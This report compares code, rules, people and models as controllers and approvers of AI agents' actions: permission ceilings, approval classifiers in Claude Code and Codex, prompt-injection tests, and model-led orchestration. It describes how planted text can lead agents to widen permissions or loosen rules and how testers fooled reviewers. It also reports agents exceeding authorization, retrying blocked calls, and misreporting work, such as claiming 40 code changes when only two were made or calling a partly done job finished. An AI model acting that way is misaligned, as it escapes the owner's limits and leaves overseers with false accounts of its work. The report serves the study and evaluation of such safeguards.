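The standard list made almost no difference because the attacks used normal project operations. The shared policy helped somewhat, but it had to let every agent edit code because one of them needed to do the repair. Most of the protection came from dividing permissions among agents.

CapScope took more than twice as long as an unrestricted team, partly because the model often repeated calls that the harness had blocked. In two of CapScope's seven failed repairs, the model had left a necessary permission out of the ceiling.

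All three successful attacks came from a project instruction file. Bouras and colleagues explain that a sub-agent can have broader permissions than its job requires, and that planted text can influence how the coordinating agent describes a job and therefore which permissions it grants. The ceiling limits this influence but doesn't remove it.

### Does a policy written by a model count as model-free?

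In all these systems, the check on each call contains no model. The systems differ in who wrote the rules, what the writer had read, and who can loosen the rules later:

| System | Who writes the rules | What a model has read when it writes them | Who can loosen them during a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seL4 team | A person | No model writes them | Nobody |
| CapScope | A model, within a format that code checks | The request and file names | The user, if the firm allows it |
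| Progent, automatic mode | A model | The request, and later the results of tool calls | The model, if approval is automatic |
| ActPlane, rules added during the task | The agent | Anything it has come across | The agent, but only its own rules |

If nobody reviews the rules a model writes, the model is part of the control plane, because it has made many decisions in advance and code only carries them out. CapScope would satisfy Bhattarai and Vu's requirement that the checker contain no language model, but the checker will still allow a harmful action if the model's proposal permits it.

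It still matters what the model has read when it writes the rules. If it has read only the owner's request, it can make mistakes, but a supplier's email can't cause them. An approval classifier that reads the email before each payment doesn't have this protection. Progent loses some of it by letting the model revise the rules after reading tool results. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) pointed out that, in an earlier version of Progent, malicious text in those results might lead the model to relax the rules.

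The newest version handles this with a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. An update from policy $P$ to policy $P'$ is a narrowing if, for every possible tool call $c$,

$$P'(c) = \text{allow} \;\Rightarrow\; P(c) = \text{allow}$$

Code automatically applies updates that tighten the rules and sends all others for approval. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6% of updates needed approval, and no attack succeeded when a careful person reviewed those updates and the initial rules.

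This check compares the new rules with the old ones, not with what the owner wants. Suppose the first policy lets the invoice agent pay any account, because the right one isn't yet known. A malicious email could then cause the model to restrict payments to the attacker's account, and the check would allow the change because it narrows the policy. The firm can prevent this by writing a permanent rule that payments may go only to accounts on file, and letting the model add restrictions within that rule. Progent supports this and doesn't let the model change the permanent rules.

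More able models will probably write better rules. When Shi and colleagues tried different models as rule writers with the same enforcement code, the attack success rate ranged from 1% to just under 5%. If models write better rules, the code would stay in place, but the model would make more of the decisions unless someone reviews what it writes. The owner of the building firm could easily check ten permanent rules once, but reviewing a new policy for every task would be much harder.

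## People, rules and models compared as approvers of actions

The owner of the building firm would struggle to review a new policy for every task, and would struggle just as much to approve every action, as many agents ask their users to do. Anthropic and OpenAI have measured how people respond to these approval requests, and each now offers a model that can answer them in the user's place. Two outside teams have also tested these models. The results allow a fairly good comparison of people with models, and a rougher one of models with rules in code.

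### Why people stop reading the prompts

In Claude Code's original mode, now called Manual, the harness asks the user before most actions that edit a file, run a shell command or reach the network. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%.

Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Plans give people more to disagree with, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. Still, people seem to pay attention to one substantial question from an agent, and much less to dozens of small ones. This loss of attention is called approval fatigue.

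Many users had also found ways to avoid the prompts. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same habits among Codex users. Inside OpenAI, a sizable minority had allowed every command that begins with "python". A harness that prompts too often can therefore protect less than one that prompts rarely, because its users turn off the checks.

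### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's replacement for the prompts is auto mode, in which a second model, an approval classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. The harness takes each action through a fixed order, which Anthropic describes in its documentation, and stops at the first step that applies:

1. Code checks the deny, ask and allow rules. Auto mode suspends very broad allow rules, such as one for all Python commands, because they would let dangerous commands skip the review.
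2. Code allows actions that only read, and edits to files inside the project folder, with exceptions for certain protected files. A programmer can review those edits later through version control, which records every change.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and the creation of sub-agents.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to err toward blocking. Actions it allows run without further review. If it flags an action, it rereads the same material in the second stage and reasons in writing before it decides. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage rarely runs.

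The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and the current version also receives the project's instruction file. The harness strips out the agent's own prose so that it can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also strips out the results of tool calls, because instructions planted in them could mislead the classifier as well as the agent.

The classifier doesn't see the agent's prose or the tool results, so it misses some useful information. If an agent asks to cancel a computing job by a number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. But when Anthropic tried including the prose and tool results, the classifier did worse on a set of real mistakes.

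The classifier applies block rules, then exceptions, then the user's intent. A user can override most block rules by asking for the exact action. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force-push, which overwrites the history on a shared server, but "force-push this branch" does.

The strictest category, "hard deny", covers sending code or secrets to outside parties, and no user request can override it. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, hard-deny rules are written in ordinary language, so a rule blocks an action only if the classifier recognizes that it applies. In the March tests, before Anthropic described this category, the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

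Anthropic recommends a different setting, `permissions.deny`, for actions that must never run. Code checks these rules before the classifier runs, but they match a command as written, so they have the weakness shown in the `git push` example. A hard-deny sentence can cover forms of an action that nobody thought to list, but the classifier will miss some of them.

A limit that the user types into the conversation, such as "don't push", is even weaker. The classifier reads it from the transcript at each check, so the limit disappears if the harness drops that message when shortening a long transcript.

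Code also handles the classifier's failures. If the classifier gives no usable answer, the harness blocks the action. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, an interactive session goes back to prompting the user.

### Ten thousand calls

For the March tests, Anthropic ran the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls from its own employees. The first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless calls and allowed the rest at once. The second stage cleared most of the flagged calls, so the two stages together blocked 0.4% of harmless calls. A wrong block usually leads to one retry, because the agent learns that the harness refused the call and looks for another way.

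Anthropic also collected 52 real cases of overeager behavior, in which an agent trying to finish a job went beyond what the user had authorized. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

Suppose the agent that made the 10,000 harmless calls also tried 100 overeager ones. The classifier would block 83 of the overeager calls and let 17 run. It would also block 40 harmless calls, so about a third of its 123 blocks would be mistakes. If the agent tried only ten overeager calls, the classifier would make about 48 blocks, and only about eight would be correct.

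The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but also lets some dangerous actions through. The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the overeager cases. A programmer whose agent makes thousands of calls couldn't tolerate 850 false alarms. The building firm might still prefer the first stage alone, because if these rates carried over to its forty invoices a month, only three or four would be wrongly flagged, and the owner could settle those by telephone.

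In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the classifier took this as consent to a force-push. Anthropic concluded that auto mode was a large improvement for people who had switched off permission prompts, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviewed each action.

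### The study of 1,053 testers

Few people review each action carefully, if a study Anthropic published in August is a good guide. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behavior it measured. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the company recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier.

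| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the classifier stopped 89%. Both missed 110, or about one in ten.

The table also shows that a second approver can add little protection. Requiring approval from both the classifier and the testers would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers approved almost every command. They caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, but would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's.

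Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue clearly lowered the testers' rate, but it can't explain all their misses, because they missed about five dangerous commands in six even early in a session.

One reason may be that the testers had little at stake. The code wasn't theirs, and they wouldn't have lost a database by making a mistake. The study is weak evidence of how well an owner would do when approving two payments a day from the firm's own account. Anthropic also designed the comparison to test its own product, and didn't explain in its post how it chose the dangerous commands. A set that resembled the classifier's block rules would have favored the classifier. The post also omits the classifier's rate of false alarms on the testers' ordinary prompts, although the March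 tests suggest that it was low.

The study is strong evidence that a classifier does better than people who click through prompts, but not that it does better than code, because the study had no group protected by tight rules or a sandbox. A sandbox without network access would have stopped any command that sent files to an outside server, whoever approved it.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the study, but users chose their own modes, and those who stayed with manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

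### Codex and its reviewer at the sandbox boundary

OpenAI's approval classifier, Auto-review, is called Guardian in the Codex source code. It sits at a different point in the harness from Anthropic's classifier. When the agent needs to go beyond Codex's sandbox, for example to use the network, it asks for approval, and Auto-review answers instead of the user.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox without model review. Auto-review checked the other 720, approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

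The reviewer is itself a Codex agent with a narrower job. It receives the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, the relevant tool calls and, unlike Anthropic's classifier, the results of those calls. It doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. Code interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews. A user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and may deny it again.

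On synthetic tests, Auto-review denied 90.3% of overeager actions. It denied 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues included attacks that delete or tamper with data, the denial rate for injections fell to 90.2%, although they considered many of the extra misses too minor to matter. Human and automated attackers also found ways to mislead Auto-review. Trębacz and colleagues are fixing those cases, but they do not expect this kind of system to provide deterministic guarantees.

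The sandbox reduces the number of actions the reviewer has to judge correctly. The 9,280 actions inside the sandbox stay confined to it however badly the reviewer judges. But the reviewer never checks a harmful action inside the sandbox, such as deleting a week's work from the project folder.

### Tests against attackers

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to test a classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Apollo then retested it on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, including those Anthropic had studied, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

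The improvement came mainly from giving the classifier more facts about its surroundings. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, the harness now checks whether any exists and passes the result to the classifier. Code can supply that fact reliably, so the classifier has less to infer.

Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to compare Claude Code with Codex on 72 prompt-injection scenarios. Each model faced each scenario ten times:

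| Agent and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude models, no approver | 0.09% on average |
| Claude models, auto mode | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, full access | 19.03% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Auto-review | 5.83% |

The Claude models resisted almost every attack without a classifier, so we can learn very little about the classifier from the fact that no attacks succeeded in auto mode. The Codex figures are better evidence that an approver helps, since the attack success rate fell by more than two-thirds. Some of that drop may be due to the sandbox, which full access turns off.

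The test has several weaknesses as a comparison between companies. Both agents used the same browser connection, which left out the protections in each company's own browser extension. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results. The attacks had been tuned to an older Claude model, which if anything should have made the test harder for Claude.

### From an option to the default

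Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview. *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommended using it only in isolated environments. On August 14, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In late October, Anthropic began making it the default in most of its other Claude apps on those plans.

Claude Code went further by making auto mode the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, beginning with version 2.1.283. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) reports that this version was out by September 28, and Soldani confirmed the starting mode in a check on November 12. Users and administrators can still choose another mode. Sessions that a program starts without a person present begin in Manual mode, as do sessions in organizations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law. When a program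 starts a session in Manual mode with nobody to ask, the harness refuses any call that needs approval unless a rule or the customer's own code approves it.

OpenAI has been more cautious with its defaults. In Codex, the user is still the default reviewer but can select Auto-review instead.

In the most widely used mode of a major coding agent, a model already approves another model's actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, and reports that teams using auto mode complete about 25% more sets of code changes.

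### Independent tests with unclear permissions

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, ran the first outside test of auto mode shortly after its launch. They wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as canceling jobs and deleting old files. Each made the goal clear but left the limits vague. Of the actions that went beyond the intended limits, 81.0% ran.

Part of the problem was that auto mode allows edits to files inside the project without review, and these made up more than a third of all the actions that changed something. But even among the actions the classifier did review, it missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues don't think these figures contradict Anthropic's 17%, and attribute the gap to the deliberately ambiguous tasks.

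In November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same 128 requests to test newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, another coding agent. Claude Code's classifier approved 54% of out-of-scope actions, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. Each classifier was about as likely to block a legitimate action as an out-of-scope one.

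Yang and colleagues then examined why the classifier missed so many out-of-scope actions. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets without saying whose. The benchmark's answer key permits deleting only the user's own files. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the classifier approved. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule like this, which appeared nowhere in the request or earlier tool results. A careful person with the same information might have approved many of them too. The high miss rates therefore show that a classifier can't enforce a limit nobody has stated, but they don't measure how it performs in everyday use.

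When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the limit, the same classifiers did far better on the same actions:

| | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With the limit stated | Legitimate actions blocked, original request | With the limit stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

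The first column differs slightly from the earlier figures because the classifiers judged the actions again and didn't always give the same verdict. Claude Code's classifier varied notably for a component that decides permissions. On the same 24 actions, it made 13 mistakes in the original run, then 10 and 16 in two repeats.

Using a stronger model did not make up for the lack of a stated limit. Codex's classifier missed 77 of 84 out-of-scope actions, and a larger OpenAI model missed 82. In Claude Code, a stronger model cut misses from 10 to 1, but only because it refused to do the second-stage review, which the harness treats as a block. Wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 legitimate actions.

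More information helped only when the limits were clear. Yang and colleagues gave nine models the same instructions. With the original requests, adding the results of earlier tool calls left the miss rate at around 60%. When the limits were stated, adding those results cut the rate from 9% to 2%. Tool results often contain the only record of who owns a job, but they can also contain planted instructions. Anthropic's decision to withhold them therefore protects the classifier from planted instructions but exposes it to errors about ownership. Yang and colleagues didn't test the classifiers against planted instructions.

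Stating the limit helped the agents more than it helped the classifiers. When the three agents repeated the 128 tasks with the added sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of Claude Code's tasks that ended in the right state rose from 25% to 94%. These were honest requests with complete and correct limits. An agent that had read a malicious email might behave differently.

### Which of these limits code could enforce

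The sentences that Yang and colleagues added name an environment, an owner and a component, as in "only files in the development area that belong to Alex". Code could compare those fields directly, as the building firm's rule table does with account numbers, provided the harness can look up who owns each file. A correct rule would miss none of the out-of-scope actions, while the products' classifiers missed between 8% and 26% even when they were given the same limit. Eight such sentences covered all 128 tasks, so the rules for a narrow job might not take long to write.

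Code could also make better use of a classifier's own findings. Codex's reviewer rates how well the user has authorized an action and how risky it is. In one run with the limits stated, it gave low authorization ratings to 30 out-of-scope actions of medium risk but approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that little harm could result. A line of code that refused every action with a low authorization rating would have stopped all 16. It would also have refused any legitimate action that the reviewer had wrongly given a low authorization rating.

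Many limits are harder to turn into code. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that people had written in instruction files for Claude Code and estimated the share that its built-in controls could enforce. An automatic count put the share at 16.6%, and checks by human readers suggested that this was too high. A permission pattern can block a command, a file or a website, but a rule such as "never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains. ActPlane's rules can express more, including an order of events, but they don't evaluate content either.

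Classifiers have their clearest advantage when an agent's action goes beyond what the user requested. In one incident at Anthropic, an engineer asked Claude for read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The classifier detected the mismatch. A rule could have banned that role, but someone would have had to anticipate the problem, and the ban would also have blocked an administrator who needed the role.

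If the building firm put a classifier behind its rule table and allowed it only to hold payments back, the owner might answer a few questions a week about payments that were really in doubt. People probably give such questions more attention than their fiftieth prompt of the day.

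## Code and models compared as directors of the work

The control plane's job includes routing as well as approving actions. In most agents, the model decides which step comes next and when to stop, but engineers disagree about whether it should.

### Two ways to pay forty invoices

The building firm could have a programmer write down the order of the steps:

```
for invoice in new_invoices():
    details = ask_model("Find the order number and amount", invoice)
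    order = find_order(details.order_number)
    if order is None or details.amount != order.amount:
        ask_owner(invoice)
    else:
        send_payment(order.supplier, order.amount)
```

In the invoice program, a model reads each scan and code does everything else. Every invoice goes through the same steps, and the program stops after the last one. The program stays the same until somebody edits it. CaMeL also runs a fixed program, but a model writes a new one for each request.

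Alternatively, the owner could type "pay this month's invoices" and let the model choose each tool call after reading the last result. If a supplier had swapped two digits in an order number, the model might find the right order and carry on, whereas the program would send the invoice to the owner. But the model might also stop after paying 37 invoices and report that it had finished. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes this failure in Claude Code, using the example of a security review in which Claude deals with 35 of 50 items and reports the job as done.

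### How small errors add up

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Code*, argue that better models will make such failures rarer but can't rule them out. A loop over forty invoices runs forty times because the programming language guarantees it. A model that picks the next invoice each time can skip one or repeat one. If each decision is right with probability $p$, and errors are independent, the chance of getting through $n$ decisions without an error is

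$$p^n, \qquad \text{for example } 0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

A model that makes each decision correctly 99% of the time would complete only about 37% of 100-decision jobs without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, it would complete about 90% of those jobs, but only about 37% of jobs with 1,000 decisions.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent, which often isn't true. Errors tend to cluster because a model that misunderstands a job will get many of its decisions wrong. In the extreme case, a model gets every decision wrong on one job in 100 and none wrong on the other 99. Each decision is then right 99% of the time, and 99% of the jobs contain no errors. Real agents probably fall somewhere in between, and Qi and colleagues don't measure where.

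Many errors can also be undone. If the agent notices and corrects nine out of ten mistakes before they matter, its chance of completing the 100-decision job rises from 37% to about 90%. An agent that opens the wrong purchase order can open another one, but it may not be able to recover a payment. The calculation is therefore most worrying for steps that can't be reversed, and payment is usually the only such step in processing an invoice.

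A fixed program doesn't remove errors inside the steps. If a model reads each invoice correctly 99% of the time, a loop over forty invoices will process them all, but the chance that every reading is correct is only about 67%.

### A program that calls the model

In Qi and colleagues' design, a programmer writes ordinary functions, some of which contain only a description of a task. When the program calls one of these, the software sends the description to a model and converts the reply to the function's return type. The program can also ask a model which stage should come next and branch on the answer. The model therefore does some routing, but it can choose only among branches already written in code, and code limits the number of steps.

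The design also keeps the model's context short. Each call receives the full text of the functions above it and a one-line summary of each finished task beside it, rather than everything that has happened so far. By the fortieth invoice, the first 39 take up only 39 lines. The context still grows by a line per invoice, so Qi and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say that its length depends on how deeply the calls are nested, not on how many steps have run.

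They tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates a desktop computer. Their agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and could take at most 15 steps. The scores for the same model without their program come from a public leaderboard, where it could take 100:

| Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.6, leaderboard | With the program in control |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser | 78.5% | 93.5% |
| Several applications | 60.2% | 80.0% |
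| Operating system | 91.7% | 100.0% |

These gains are large, but they don't come from a controlled experiment. The two agents may have had different tools and prompts, and a "step" may have covered more work in one than in the other. The paper's headline comparison, 86.8% against 72.1%, is even weaker evidence, because the 86.8% covers only these three groups of tasks and the leaderboard figure appears to cover more. Qi and colleagues limit their claim to work with a known structure, and accept that open-ended research may go better with a model in charge.

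### Bernstein's ban on models in scheduling

Bernstein is an open-source program that runs teams of coding agents. Its decision record *ADR-006* (March 2026) keeps language models out of scheduling, task assignment and retries. The scheduler doesn't load the code for calling a model. A model may split a goal into tasks before scheduling starts, and a person can correct the resulting list. Users can also turn on model reviews of finished work.

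The developers had tried putting a model in charge during a competition, where a manager model called PAPA had to keep the other agents supplied with tasks. Bernstein's *Deterministic vs. LLM-Based Orchestration* describes the run, which involved 12 agents and 737 tasks over 47 hours. The manager repeatedly went idle, and the other agents ran out of work. One agent produced no code and posted 283 messages, about half of them to report that it had nothing to do. Another reported 40 code changes but had made only two. The developers estimate that about three of the 12 agents did real work.

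The people who ran this small pilot went on to build the alternative, Bernstein, and they changed more than the scheduler. Bernstein's agents exit after one to three tasks, while the competition's agents stayed open indefinitely. Short-lived agents can't sit idle for hours, whether code or a model assigns their work. The developers' claim that Bernstein's agents spend nearly 100% of their time on useful work comes from a cost model, not a measured run. They acknowledge having no controlled benchmark yet, and Bernstein's documentation dismisses numerical claims that it beats rival systems as "marketing theater" until they can run those systems under the same conditions.

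They also acknowledge that the scheduler can't make a new plan if a task reveals that the original was wrong, so someone has to call the planning model again or add tasks to the queue. They recommend model-led scheduling for jobs with fewer than about 20 tasks and four agents, especially when the tasks are loosely defined.

### A controlled comparison on business procedures

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the best recent test of the two approaches in *AgentOrch*. They collected 650 business procedures that involve tools such as Slack, Jira and Salesforce, and created 3,220 variants with different inputs and conditions. In one setup, a model wrote a complete workflow before it had any of the inputs, and code then ran the workflow without calling the model again. In the other, the model chose one tool call at a time and read each result. The score depends on whether the agent made the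 right calls in the right order and whether it caused the right changes and no others.

| Model | Workflow written in advance | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.1% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 28.1% | 50.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 19.2% | 62.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.4% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, with reasoning | 59.9% | 68.4% |

For every model tested, working step by step was more accurate than writing the whole workflow at once, although it took 23 times as many model calls on average across three models. This counts against a simple version of the compounding argument, in which more calls bring more failures. A model that writes the whole workflow makes much the same decisions, but it can't correct any of them after seeing a result.

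Most of the failures were ordinary. Many workflows never ran because they passed the wrong kind of value to a tool or referred to a result that didn't exist. When Liu and colleagues let models revise their workflows after trial runs, scores rose by about six points. In the three models they analyzed further, 93% of the gain came from repairing invalid workflows. Error messages from a check before the first run alone produced about three-quarters of the gain.

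Fixed code could complete every task in the benchmark, because each procedure began as a working fixed workflow, which Liu and colleagues ran to produce the correct answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show that step-by-step agents beat fixed programs written by people. The models had trouble writing such programs from a description without testing them. The building firm pays invoices the same way every month, so a programmer can write the workflow once, test it on last year's invoices and reuse it.

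A firm could also start with a model in charge and gradually replace it with code. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) describes a system that extracts fixed workflows from records of agent runs that have proved reliable. A job run by agents uses 10,000 to 50,000 tokens, and a fixed workflow uses none. The control code grows as the firm learns which parts of the job are routine.

### The bitter lesson

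The case for letting models direct the work often starts from "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a problem into AI systems, which helps at first, but that general methods using more computation later overtake those systems. This happened in chess, Go and speech recognition. Applied to agents, the argument is that a hand-written order of steps is also built-in knowledge, which better models will not need.

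Results from coding agents give this some support. Barbaste and colleagues note that the reported scores for Mini-SWE-Agent, the harness of about 100 lines, are in the same range as those for systems roughly a thousand times larger, although the tests used different models at different times. They also cite older work in which Agentless, a fixed pipeline for finding, fixing and testing bugs, was competitive with agents that chose their own steps. A simple harness can therefore do well whether a model or a program directs the work.

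Thariq Shihipar and Sid Bidasaria, who work on Claude Code, give a more recent version of the argument in Anthropic's post. They write that people once had to write a general harness, but Claude is now "intelligent enough to write a custom harness" for a particular job. They still keep the structure. For large jobs, Claude writes a short program that starts sub-agents, loops over the work and collects the results, and ordinary code runs it. A loop in code won't stop partway through a list, at item 35 for example, and each sub-agent starts with a fresh context.

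In this design, the model writes the steps instead of a programmer, but code still executes them. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program can't read the clock or generate random numbers, which helps make it repeatable. A relaunched run makes the same calls, and finished sub-agents return their saved results. The user can read the program before it starts and save it for later.

Sutton's argument is about methods for getting better results, and only part of an agent's control logic consists of such methods. "Look up the order before reading the attachments" is advice about how to do the work, and a better model may not need it. But "Ask me about payments above $2,000" is a limit the owner chose, and greater ability alone doesn't entitle a model to spend the owner's money without asking.

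### Models trained to direct other models

Developers can also train a model specifically to direct the work. Su, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ToolOrchestra*, trained a small model at NVIDIA to decide which tools and larger models to call. It has 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They used reinforcement learning with this reward for each run:

$$R = \begin{cases} P \cdot M & \text{if the run solves the task} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

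$M$ is a list of measurements, including correctness, money spent, time taken and the number of calls to each tool. $P$ contains the weight the user gives to each measurement. A cheap run earns nothing if it fails, but it can earn more than an expensive run if it succeeds.

The resulting model, Orchestrator, scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, compared with 35.1% for GPT-5 with basic tools. It cost an average of 9 cents per question across that test and another, compared with 30 cents for GPT-5. On τ²-Bench, which tests agents that use tools while dealing with a customer, it scored 80.2% and GPT-5 scored 77.7%. OpenAI had reported 84.2% for GPT-5, which Su and colleagues couldn't reproduce. These models are now old, but one result still shows that a strong model isn't automatically a good director. When GPT-5 itself could call other models, its score on Humanity's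 Last Exam dropped to 21.2%, because it kept handing work to the weaker GPT-5-mini.

*DynaFlow* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same with a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B. Before training, requiring the model to write workflows for sub-agents lowered its accuracy on five of six benchmarks. The researchers then trained it on examples from a stronger model, leaving out those with bad habits, such as telling a sub-agent which answer to confirm when it was supposed to check independently. After training, the system answered 88.1% of questions correctly, compared with 77.2% for the best alternative built on the same model.

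Most of that lead came from web search, because one benchmark, HotpotQA, depends on looking things up and the best alternative had no search tool. On the other five benchmarks, the trained system answered 439 of 488 questions correctly and the alternative answered 435. The gain from training is more convincing, because the same system with the same sub-agents answered only 359 of those questions before training.

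Companies already sell products in which a model directs other models. The Decoder reported in June 2026 that Sakana AI, a Tokyo startup, had launched Fugu, a language model trained to call other companies' models. Sakana presents Fugu as a competitor to Anthropic's Fable 5 and as a way to depend less on any single supplier, though Fugu still depends on the models it calls.

In August 2025, OpenAI brought a much simpler learned router to a huge audience when it launched GPT-5. For each message, the router in ChatGPT chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. It broke on launch day, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this had made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent than it was. Many users also disliked losing the choice of model. Within days, OpenAI restored an older model for paying customers and let users choose between the fast and slower modes. The failure annoyed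 users and made answers worse, but it didn't expand what ChatGPT was permitted to do.

### Harnesses that models rewrite

A model can also improve the software around it, called the harness. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started with a coding agent whose only tool ran shell commands. In each round, the agent attempted 89 command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench 2 benchmark. A second agent analyzed the failures. A third edited the harness and predicted which tasks its edits would fix or break, and the system undid edits that didn't work. All three agents used GPT-5.4.

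Over ten rounds, lasting about 32 hours in total, the share of tasks completed rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. OpenAI's own Codex harness scored 71.9%. The improved harness also raised the scores of three models from other companies by 5 to 10 points. On a separate set of 500 programming tasks, however, it beat the original harness by only 0.4 points, or about two tasks, while using 12% fewer tokens.

The model made the harness bigger, although the bitter lesson might suggest that a capable model would strip it down. It wrote a 1,364-line shell tool and code that forces a final check before the agent can finish. In this experiment, the model gained more from changing code than from writing itself instructions. When Lin, Liu and colleagues added the new parts to the original harness one at a time, the tools, the memory and the code that controls the loop each helped, but the new written instructions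 lowered the score by 2.3 points.

The third agent predicted about half of the tasks that its edits fixed, but only 11% of those that they broke. These missed predictions are tolerable on a benchmark, where the next round reveals the damage and the system can undo the edit, but they would be much less so if an edit had removed a payment check.

Lin, Liu and colleagues limited this risk by letting the third agent write only inside the harness folder. The agent couldn't change the test that scored the work, the choice of model or the amount of reasoning allowed. They still describe the system as a research prototype without a complete set of safeguards. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes a wider ambition for this kind of engineering, which might also revise permission levels, routing rules and points of human review.

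### Routing that carries authority

Some routing decisions affect only the quality and cost of the work, while others determine what the agent is able to do:

| Decision at the building firm | What a wrong choice could cause |
|---|---|
| Which invoice to process next | A late payment |
| Whether to use a cheap or an expensive model to draft a reply | A clumsy email or a higher bill |
| Whether to look for a matching order | Payment for something nobody ordered |
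| Which sub-agent gets an invoice, and with which tools | An agent that reads outside email can also send money |
| Whether the owner's review is needed | A large payment without approval |

Nearly all the evidence for trained orchestrators concerns quality and cost. ToolOrchestra's reward has terms for correctness, money, time and preferred tools, but none for staying within permissions. If skipping a review saved time and the task still counted as solved, the reward would favor skipping it. DynaFlow's benchmarks are questions with known answers, so a bad route can waste tokens or give a wrong answer, but can't move anyone's money. AgentOrch comes closer to testing whether an orchestrator stays within permissions, because its score penalizes unintended changes, but its procedures contain no attacks.

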